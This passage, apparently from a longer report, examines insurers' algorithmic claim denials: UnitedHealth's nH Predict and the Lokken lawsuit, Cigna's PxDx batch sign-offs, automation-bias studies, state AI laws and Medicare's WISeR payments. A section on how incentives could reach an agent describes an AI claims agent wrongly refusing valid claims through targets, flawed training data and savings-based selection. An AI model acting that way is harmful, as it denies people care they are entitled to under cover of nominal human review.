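A wrong denial saves an insurer money unless the policyholder appeals, so insurers have much less reason to look for wrong denials than for forged photographs and hidden instructions, which cost them money. The best-known American dispute over wrong denials concerns nH Predict, a tool the health insurer UnitedHealth uses to predict how long patients will stay in nursing facilities.

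### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In a version called Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits for a fixed payment per member, most of it from the government. The payment doesn't rise when a member spends an extra week in a nursing facility, so the insurer bears the cost.

After a bad fall, an older patient often goes from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for nursing and physical therapy. Medicare covers the stay only while the patient needs skilled care every day and can't practically get it anywhere else, so the insurer has to keep deciding whether the patient still qualifies. UnitedHealth gave this work to a company called naviHealth in July 2019 and bought the company in May 2020.

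nH Predict compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, as the insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. It estimates the length of the patient's stay, how much ability they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and whether they are likely to return to the hospital, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

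These estimates are useful for planning. A nurse who learns in the first week that a patient will probably leave around day 18 has time to arrange home care. But an estimate based on similar patients can't establish that this patient is ready to leave. If nH Predict gave the median stay with perfect accuracy, about half of similar patients would still stay longer.

### What the patients allege

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, they allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care, although its policy documents said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

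Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's account of the complaint, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

Potter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. One percent of a 20-day stay is about five hours, so the target was probably an average across many patients. Even that would be strict, because an employee with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, would have a total margin of 10 days. One patient who needed two extra weeks would exceed that unless others left early. The 2023 target can't explain Lokken's denial the year before, though naviHealth may have had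 similar targets then.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the allegations. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), it admits that medical records show Lokken's fractures, that appeals were submitted on his behalf, and that his plan didn't cover his care after the denial.

UnitedHealth Group says that nH Predict is a guide and that only doctors deny care. NaviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. The company says the directors review each patient's clinical information individually and don't rely on nH Predict.

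But the company also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, although they can choose other dates. The prediction could therefore influence who is denied cover even if doctors make every denial, as UnitedHealth says, and never see the prediction. Suppose each review carries a 5 percent chance of a wrong denial. A patient whose only review is on day 20 has a 5 percent chance of wrongly losing cover, while a patient with reviews on days 14, 17 and 20 has a 14 percent chance.

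The coordinators' targets matter for the same reason. A coordinator can't refuse care, but one under pressure to shorten stays can refer more cases to a doctor for review. The dispute over Cigna's PxDx is mainly about a separate question, how carefully the doctor then reviews them.

### What Senate investigators found

An October 2024 report on Medicare Advantage insurers by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites this finding in its *Order* (2026).

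This is stronger evidence than a plaintiff's allegation, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and review process at the same time as its software, and the pandemic disrupted nursing care soon afterward. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and the court accepted that UnitedHealth doesn't use the tool for those. A breakdown by type of facility would help, because a similar rise where nH Predict isn't used would point to some other cause.

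A higher denial rate doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong. Some patients stay in nursing facilities longer than they need to, and Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control such costs.

### What the court has decided

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. In June he limited the contract claims to breaches of the terms in UnitedHealth's own coverage documents.

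The case is therefore mainly about who made the decisions. If the patients prove that software replaced the promised doctors, they could win without showing how many denials were medically wrong. The argument also depends on a promise that UnitedHealth put in writing, so it would be less useful to patients whose insurers promised less.

On March 9, 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on why naviHealth developed nH Predict, what benefits it expected, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers projected savings on post-acute care, the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommend care, and the work of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board. Some records go back to 2017, so the patients can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool.

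The court refused to make UnitedHealth produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. It also refused requests for all employee disciplinary records and for broad financial data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The missing data may matter more than the code, because outside experts could use it to check whether the predictions were systematically too short. But if the pressure to deny came from targets and instructions to staff, the records the court did order are the right place to look for evidence of it.

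In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. One of the patients' theories is that they overpaid for their insurance because it lacked the human review they were promised. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth had known about this theory for years and raised the defense too late. It also cites a Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't protect an insurer that had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. What UnitedHealth told Medicare about its claims process could therefore become important.

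On September 1, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the new defense but did not rule on whether it would succeed (Elkins, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). She also gave the patients' experts another month and asked for proposals on later deadlines. Her earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the patients until December 31, 2026 to request class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The case was due to be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates could be postponed.

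### Why the tool doesn't have a known 90 percent error rate

Many accounts of the lawsuit say nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. Potter traces this figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

On these figures, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 percent to 99.98 percent.

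Patients who appeal probably aren't typical of everyone who is denied. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal than one who was ready to go home anyway. If 10 percent of the denials were wrong, the complaint's figures would fit if wrongly denied patients were 81 times as likely to appeal as the others. If half were wrong, the figures would fit if they were nine times as likely. Some of the sickest patients may also have valid claims but be unable to appeal, which would tend to make the success rate of appeals understate the share of denials that were wrong.

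A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the tool made an error. The doctor may have misjudged the case, or the patient may have sent better records with the appeal. To test nH Predict, researchers would have to compare its predictions with how long patients needed care. Independent doctors could estimate the error rate of the denials by reviewing a random sample. A sample of 200 cases would give an estimate accurate to within about 7 percentage points, which would be far more informative than the reversal rate.

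### How much a wrong denial is worth

On average, refusing a valid claim worth L saves the insurer L(1 − ar), where a is the chance that the policyholder appeals and r is the chance that the appeal succeeds. Any penalties and the cost of handling appeals reduce this saving.

Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the denials and won more than 80 percent of the appeals. These figures cover all kinds of care, not just nursing facilities. At an 80 percent reversal rate, appeals would have overturned about 307,000 denials and left 2.9 million in place.

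If the same rates apply to a valid claim for $10,000 of nursing care, refusing it saves the insurer $9,040 on average. Spending $200 on each appeal would reduce this by only $24. Making appeals more accurate would barely reduce it either, since the insurer would still save $8,800 if every appeal succeeded. If half of patients appealed and 80 percent of those appeals succeeded, the saving would drop to $6,000, so software that makes appeals easier could have a much larger effect.

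However, people with valid claims may be more likely to appeal and win than people with invalid ones. Successful appeals overturn 9.6 percent of all denials. If 20 percent of denials are wrong, and every successful appeal corrects a wrong one, appeals correct 48 percent of the wrong denials. The table shows how the insurer's incentive changes with the share of denials that are wrong. The last column is the penalty per successful appeal that would remove the gain from wrongly refusing a $10,000 claim, ignoring handling costs.

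| Denials that are wrong | Wrong denials corrected on appeal | Value the insurer keeps from wrong denials | Penalty needed per successful appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.6% | 90.4% | $94,000 |
| 50% | 19.2% | 80.8% | $42,000 |
| 20% | 48% | 52% | $11,000 |
| 10% | 96% | 4% | $400 |

Appeals could already remove most of the insurer's incentive to deny claims wrongly if few denials are wrong, but removing it would take a very large penalty if many are. The complaint's figures imply a much stronger incentive, because successful appeals would correct only 0.18 percent of denials. Even if one denial in 100 were wrong, the insurer would keep 82 percent of the money it saved through wrong denials.

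The formula also assumes that a successful appeal makes the insurer pay the full amount. In a nursing facility, a patient who can't afford to pay for the stay during the appeal may go home before it ends. The insurer won't have to pay for two weeks of care that the patient never received, so it can save money even when it loses the appeal.

### How the incentive could reach an agent

Managers could pass this incentive on to a claims agent without ordering it to refuse valid claims, most simply by giving it a target. If they told the agent to keep nursing stays close to the predicted length, it could schedule earlier reviews, ask for more documents or escalate more cases where patients stayed longer than expected. Each step might look reasonable, and a rule against automatic refusals wouldn't prevent any of them.

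An agent trained on past decisions also learns their mistakes, and successful appeals would remove few of them. Suppose 300 of an insurer's 1,000 old denials were wrong. If 12 percent of the wrongly denied patients appealed and won, the insurer could remove those 36 cases from the training data. Of the remaining 964 denials, 264 would still be wrong, or 27 percent, compared with 30 percent before.

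Predictions can also become self-fulfilling. If an insurer ends stays early and adds those stays to its database, the next model will predict shorter stays for similar patients. If each new version cut the average prediction by 5 percent, a 20-day stay would become about 15.5 days after five versions. There is no public evidence that this happened with nH Predict. An insurer could prevent it by training the model on medical assessments of when patients were ready to leave, instead of the dates their cover ended.

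Comparing agents by recorded savings can also lead an insurer to choose one that wrongly refuses more claims. For example, an insurer might test two agents on the same claims, worth $10,000 each. One agent refuses 100 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and the other refuses 150, 50 of them wrongly. If 12 percent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, and nobody else does, the insurer will record savings of $988,000 from the first agent and $1.44 million from the second. It would probably choose the second, even though 40 of that agent's 50 extra refusals were wrong. A manager who made this choice might sincerely believe that the agent was better at finding invalid claims.

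### What pushes the other way

A wrong denial can cost an insurer money later. If a patient goes home too early and falls, the same Medicare Advantage plan usually has to pay for the hospital stay. If an early discharge raised the chance of a $15,000 hospital stay by 20 percentage points, it would cost the insurer $3,000 on average, or about a third of the $9,040 saving. The insurer has less financial reason to avoid a wrong denial when the harm appears slowly or falls mostly on the patient's family.

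Bad-faith damages deter wrong denials more directly, but they seem to protect Medicare Advantage patients less than people with home or car insurance. In *Lokken*, the court dismissed claims that would have required it to judge whether the clinical decisions were reasonable, and the surviving good-faith claim depends on the insurance contract.

A class action could still change the incentive considerably because it can compensate people who never appealed. The proposed class includes everyone who bought a UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage plan and has lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. If the patients win damages for the whole class, a low appeal rate will protect the company less. The dispute over the filed-rate defense matters partly for this reason, although the patients also have another theory of damages based on the broken contract terms.

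Concern for reputation probably also discourages wrong denials, but a healthy 66-year-old choosing a plan can't compare how often insurers wrongly refuse nursing care. Regulators could require insurers to measure this. The federal agency that runs Medicare regulates insurers' reviews, but UnitedHealth Group points out that the agency also sees them as an important way to reduce unnecessary care. The agency therefore has reasons to want both fewer wrong denials and fewer wrong approvals.

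### When an employer pays the claims

An insurer's incentives change when someone else pays the claims. Many large American employers are self-insured, which means they pay their employees' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to process the claims. The insurer doesn't save L by refusing one of these claims.

Kraft Heinz, Whirlpool, Ralph Lauren, W.W. Grainger, Aramark and Sterling Jewelers sued UnitedHealth in October 2026 (Goforth, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, others sue UnitedHealth for alleged improper handling of claims*). The employers allege that the company routinely approved false, fraudulent and inflated claims and paid them from the employers' health plans while collecting undisclosed fees (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*).

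Two of these employers had already made similar accusations against another insurer, Aetna. Kraft Heinz's benefits committee alleged that Aetna automatically approved improper claims, including thousands of duplicates, without human review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kraft Panel Sues Aetna for Health Plan Missteps, Claims Data* (2023). It also alleged that Aetna used "less rigorous" standards for self-insured plans than for plans it insured itself. Grainger (2024) alleged in its complaint that Aetna didn't use the fraud prevention techniques it regularly used for its own insured plans.

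These are also only allegations, but the incentive for such conduct is easy to see. If checking a claim costs $40 and prevents an average of $80 in false payments, an insurer that pays its own claims gains $40 by checking. An insurer that only administers the plan loses $40, unless the employer pays for the check or the contract rewards the insurer for preventing fraud. Fees could even make overpayment profitable. Kraft Heinz's committee alleged that Aetna kept the difference when a doctor or hospital accepted less than the plan had paid, Bloomberg Law reported.

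An employer could therefore have the opposite problem from a Medicare Advantage patient, even if the same insurer used the same agent for both. The lawsuits alone can't show that insurers behave this way, because patients sue over wrong refusals and employers sue over wrong payments. A better test would compare an insurer's decisions on similar claims from the two kinds of plan. If the insurer refused far more of the claims it had to pay itself, that would be strong evidence that its own money was affecting its decisions.

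## Cigna's PxDx: when a doctor's signature takes seconds

UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny care. The health insurer Cigna says much the same about PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The dispute over PxDx is about how little a doctor can do and still count as having made the decision.

PxDx is a matching rule, not an AI agent. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses it thinks justify each one. When a doctor bills for something on the list, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its medical directors.

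In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, drawing on internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

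Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims takes 100 hours. Five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, and two months contain only about 1,400 hours.

### Why the quick signature saved money

In 2014 Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the patient's file, and it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. Citing Cigna's records, ProPublica reports that officials expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year as a result and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

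Former executives said a denial normally passes through a nurse and a medical director and can cost a few hundred dollars to process. At $200 each, reviewing those 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than denying them would save. Cigna's realistic alternative to a quick signature was therefore to keep paying the claims, but it added the test to the list instead.

The company also expected few people to object. One internal document estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

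Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of those who did. He had bone pain, and his own doctor ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary." On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

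The second Cigna doctor presumably spent more than 1.2 seconds on the case, but the outside reviewer still judged the decision wrong. A slower review doesn't help much if the doctor applies the same rule as the software.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna says PxDx speeds up payment and that 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically. It reviews claims for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and its denials make up less than 1 percent of all Cigna claims. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill patients for the denied amount.

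The 94 percent figure is compatible with ProPublica's count of 300,000 denials in two months. If those denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, the system checked five million claims and paid 4.7 million of them. At that pace, it would deny 1.8 million claims a year while paying 94 percent of those it checked.

Cigna also says that a doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated diagnosis code and have it paid automatically. This makes clerical mistakes easy to fix, but it also gives doctors a reason to learn which codes Cigna pays for, since more than 200 of them justify a vitamin D test. The software can't distinguish a code that corrects a mistake from one chosen to get the claim paid, and neither can a medical director who doesn't open the file.

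The company says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to Cigna. That is plausible for self-insured employers, but less so for plans in which Cigna bears the cost. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that the system had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars."

### What the court said about pushing a button

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in July 2023, patients allege that Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, but that PxDx decided instead. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because its doctors used the tool.

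Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described Cigna's position as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." Drozd found that this conflicts with the plan's plain language, even under the legal standard most favorable to Cigna.

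He also allowed a claim to proceed under a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. He wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

At that stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the patients still have to prove them. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial. Cigna doesn't mention the patient's medical record, so even by its own account the doctor may review little more than the information the software used.

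The patients lost other parts of the case. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd dismissed their claims about PxDx. He also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. As in *Lokken*, the remaining case is mainly about who made the decisions, not whether they were medically right.

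By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Two patients, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained as named plaintiffs. The court's *Minute Order* (2026) gave them until October 15 to request class certification, and both sides asked to move the deadline to October 29 in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial date is November 30, 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

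### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

The criticism of PxDx assumes that a doctor who looked properly would catch wrong denials. Researchers have found in other settings that people often miss an automated system's mistakes. This is called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when there is good evidence against it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right grade 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

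At these rates, the inexperienced group was right on about 62 percent of those 40 mammograms. They would have scored 70 percent by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced group scored about 71 percent, so even their review added almost nothing to the machine's accuracy.

Explanations don't necessarily fix this. Jabbour and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73 percent accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

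People in some workplaces are better at catching a tool's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline with help from a risk score. A technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some calls. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

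None of these studies involved insurance claims, but the difference between them is suggestive. The hotline staff had the caller's account as well as the score, which gave them some independent basis for noticing when a score looked wrong. A medical director who sees only two mismatched codes has no such basis, and looking at them for five minutes wouldn't provide one. But the radiologists had the images, so access to the evidence isn't enough by itself.

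Cigna's doctors also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. If only 5 percent of patients appeal, a doctor who wrongly denies 100 claims might hear about five of them. ProPublica reports that each doctor did get a monthly scorecard on how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

Careful review of every claim would be expensive too. Suppose one in 20 of the 300,000 denied claims was valid, and a doctor who spent five minutes on each denied claim would catch half of the valid ones. Doctors would spend 25,000 hours correcting 7,500 denials, or more than three hours per correction, for bills of a few hundred dollars each. Asking the patient's doctor for the missing diagnosis before refusing to pay would probably be cheaper.

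### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm, because a person's presence makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets its makers and users avoid responsibility for it.

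Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. An insurer could produce similar evidence by secretly adding some valid claims to the queue of proposed denials and counting how many its doctors approved. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each claim would probably approve almost none of them.

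PxDx fits his description of false reassurance well. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried a doctor's signature, which suggested a medical judgment that, according to former employees, nobody had made. But the California case shows a benefit of human-oversight rules that Green tends to understate. The patients could challenge PxDx because their plans and a state law said that a qualified person had to decide. If Cigna had been free to let software refuse claims, the patients would have had to show that the refusals were wrong, and they lost that part of their case.

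### What state laws require of the reviewer

As of April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in health coverage decisions, according to the health research group KFF, whose count was reported by Digital Health Insights. Several more states have passed such laws since. The laws differ in what the reviewer must do, and PxDx would have broken some of them but not others.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity unless a licensed physician with relevant expertise has reviewed and decided the case, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Bipartisan Revolt Against Algorithmic Denials*. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances, and it covers software tools in general as well as AI. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the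 files would not meet these requirements.

Texas's SB 815 goes further. It bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination," the American Medical Association reports, but lets them use one for paperwork and fraud detection. PxDx would very likely have broken this rule, because the mismatch the software flagged was at least part of the reason for each denial. The state insurance commissioner can audit and inspect the tools.

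Nebraska's LB 77 is much weaker. It prohibits using AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care, and requires insurers to disclose that they use it, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer could argue that a doctor's click means AI wasn't the sole basis, or that a list of matching codes isn't AI. Cigna already says PxDx involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning, and its formal answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm."

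Some newer laws are more explicit about reviewers' independence. From January 2027, Utah's SB 319 will require health professionals to base denials on their own medical judgment, "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations" (Holland & Knight, 2026). Insurers will also have to publish their approval and denial statistics, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*. Georgia's SB 444, effective at the same time, requires a qualified person to conduct a review involving a clinical peer before AI can issue a denial, and the AI can't override the peer's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. If these laws applied to PxDx, the process ProPublica described would fail both standards.

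These laws might not apply to PxDx, because many of them are mainly about prior authorization and PxDx handled bills for treatment that patients had already received. The Washington and Iowa rules, as described, would not have covered it. Washington's SB 5395 allows only licensed or qualified health professionals to refuse a prior authorization request, and RISE Health says insurers must report each year on denials made with the help of AI. Iowa's HF 2635 lets AI do only the initial review of prior authorization requests and requires a qualified reviewer to make any denial based on medical necessity.

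The other laws vary in similar ways:

| State law | What it requires | How PxDx would fare |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama SB 63 | AI can't be the only decision-maker, the decision should reflect the patient's own circumstances, and the insurer must disclose its use of AI | Would fail on the patient's circumstances, if the law covers bills after treatment |
| Arizona's 2026 law | A physician licensed in Arizona must personally review and sign any AI-based denial of a claim or prior authorization | The signature would pass, but the review wouldn't |
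| Maryland HB 820 | An AI tool must take account of medical history and individual circumstances, and the state can inspect it | Would fail if code matching counts as AI |
| Indiana HB 1271 | AI can't be the sole basis for downcoding (paying for a cheaper service than the one billed) without a health professional's review | Covers a different decision |

The Alabama entry is based on *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (Becker's Payer Issues, 2026), and the others are based on AlgeriaTech, the Kansas Legislative Research Department and RISE Health.

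A slower version of PxDx could probably comply with HB 3675, an Oklahoma bill that would require a qualified person to review each decision. According to Mondaq, the bill wouldn't require the reviewer to exercise independent judgment or stop them from relying on the AI's output.

None of these requirements sets a minimum review time. A minimum would be easy to check, but reviewers could easily meet it by leaving a file open on the screen. An auditor could learn more from how often reviewers open the medical record and how often they disagree with the software. The 1.2-second average came from Cigna's own records, so a regulator with the power to inspect them could have found it before journalists did.

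State insurance laws also generally don't apply to self-insured health plans, which cover many of the people whose claims Cigna processes. All the laws described here concern health insurance, so a home insurer wouldn't break any of them by having an employee approve an agent's denials in batches, including the denial of the claim for the flooded kitchen. The homeowner would have to rely on the wording of her policy, general rules on fair claims handling and the law of bad faith.

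## Medicare's WISeR pilot: paying AI reviewers from the spending they prevent

Medicare's WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot, which began in January 2026, pays technology companies a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a treatment. The government has published the formula for these payments. In the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Cigna, by contrast, outsiders have to estimate what each company gained from a refusal.

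The pilot covers traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly for each service and has rarely made them ask permission first. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose 13 services for the first year, including steroid injections for back pain, neck fusions, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Emergency care is exempt.

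A different company reviews the requests in each of six states. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* lists Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The vendors' software can approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to review the case before any refusal. Little is public about how the software works. Innovaccer has told Ohio doctors that it tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, which could describe anything from a search tool to an agent.

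### Asking first or billing first

A doctor who wants to implant a nerve stimulator can ask for prior authorization. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if a delay would endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

Nobody can appeal the refusal itself, only a denied claim, so the doctor must first perform the procedure and bill Medicare. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says the doctor must give the patient a notice beforehand that Medicare may not cover the procedure. A patient who can't risk paying for it will probably go without it, leaving no claim to appeal.

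The doctor can also skip prior authorization and bill Medicare after the procedure. The regional contractor that pays Medicare's claims then holds the payment while the vendor asks for the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the vendor then has three days to decide. Doctors and patients can appeal a denial at this stage, because the doctor has already filed a claim.

CMS calls prior authorization optional, while a background paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026) calls the pilot "effectively mandatory." The committee's description is reasonable for expensive procedures. Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a stimulator service in 2024, and few hospitals would want to implant the device without knowing whether they would be paid.

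### The fee for refusing a $10,000 service

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the method for calculating a vendor's fee, which amounts to this formula:

fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient received the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It removes savings Medicare would have made without the vendor. The quality multiplier is 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the vendor's score for accuracy, speed and other measures.

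Suppose a service has a typical price of $10,000 and the patient pays 20 percent. The benchmark is then $8,000. A 10 percent discount reduces it to $7,200, and the vendor's 25 percent share of that is $1,800. A vendor with a middling quality score gets $1,710, and one with the worst possible score gets $1,620.

When the doctor bills first, CMS uses the same steps but starts from the amount Medicare would have paid on that claim instead of an average. (Some accounts give the vendors' share as up to 20 percent, a figure that Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* attributes to the foundation. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.)

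The vendor earns nothing when it approves a request, however careful its review. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no financial stake in the outcome, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

### When a wrong refusal still pays

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the design discourages wrong refusals. The agency audits decisions, reduces the fees of inaccurate vendors, and makes vendors bear the cost of every repeated request. A vendor gets no fee if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and must return the fee if someone later wins an appeal.

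The quality multiplier is the weakest of these safeguards. A vendor with 1,000 correct refusals of the $10,000 service in a quarter would earn $1.8 million with a good score. If it added 112 wrong refusals that nobody overturned and fell to the lowest score, it would still earn slightly more. The wrong refusals might not reduce its payment rate, because any score of 85 percent or higher brings full payment. If the score depended only on how many refusals the auditors agreed with, 15 percent of refusals could be wrong without a penalty.

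Repeated requests are a better safeguard, but how well they work depends on the price of the service. The table assumes the same patient share and discount as before, and that a second review costs the vendor $100 and always leads to approval. The third column shows how many wrongly refused requests doctors would have to abandon for the vendor to break even on wrong refusals. The last column shows the vendor's average gain if doctors abandon 30 percent of them.

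| Price of the service | Fee for a refusal | Abandoned requests needed to break even | Gain per wrong refusal if 30% are abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $90 | 53% | −$43 |
| $2,000 | $360 | 22% | $38 |
| $10,000 | $1,800 | 5% | $470 |
| $20,000 | $3,600 | 3% | $1,010 |

A vendor would usually lose money by wrongly refusing a cheap injection, but it could profit from wrongly refusing an expensive implant even if most doctors tried again. Nobody has published the share of refused requests that doctors abandon.

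If a doctor asks again after the 120-day limit, CMS treats it as a new request, so the vendor appears to keep its fee for the first refusal even if it now approves the treatment. The vendor might also earn a second fee by refusing again, although CMS says elsewhere that it pays only once per patient for a given service.

Appeals add little deterrent against wrongful denials, because a patient can appeal only after having the treatment. If the appeal succeeds, the vendor just loses its fee, which leaves it no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from its costs and any effect on its quality score.

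A WISeR vendor keeps less than a quarter of what a refusal saves, a smaller share than the insurer keeps in the wrong-denial formula. But if a patient it wrongly refused ends up in the hospital, Medicare pays the whole bill. A Medicare Advantage plan would usually have to pay that bill itself.

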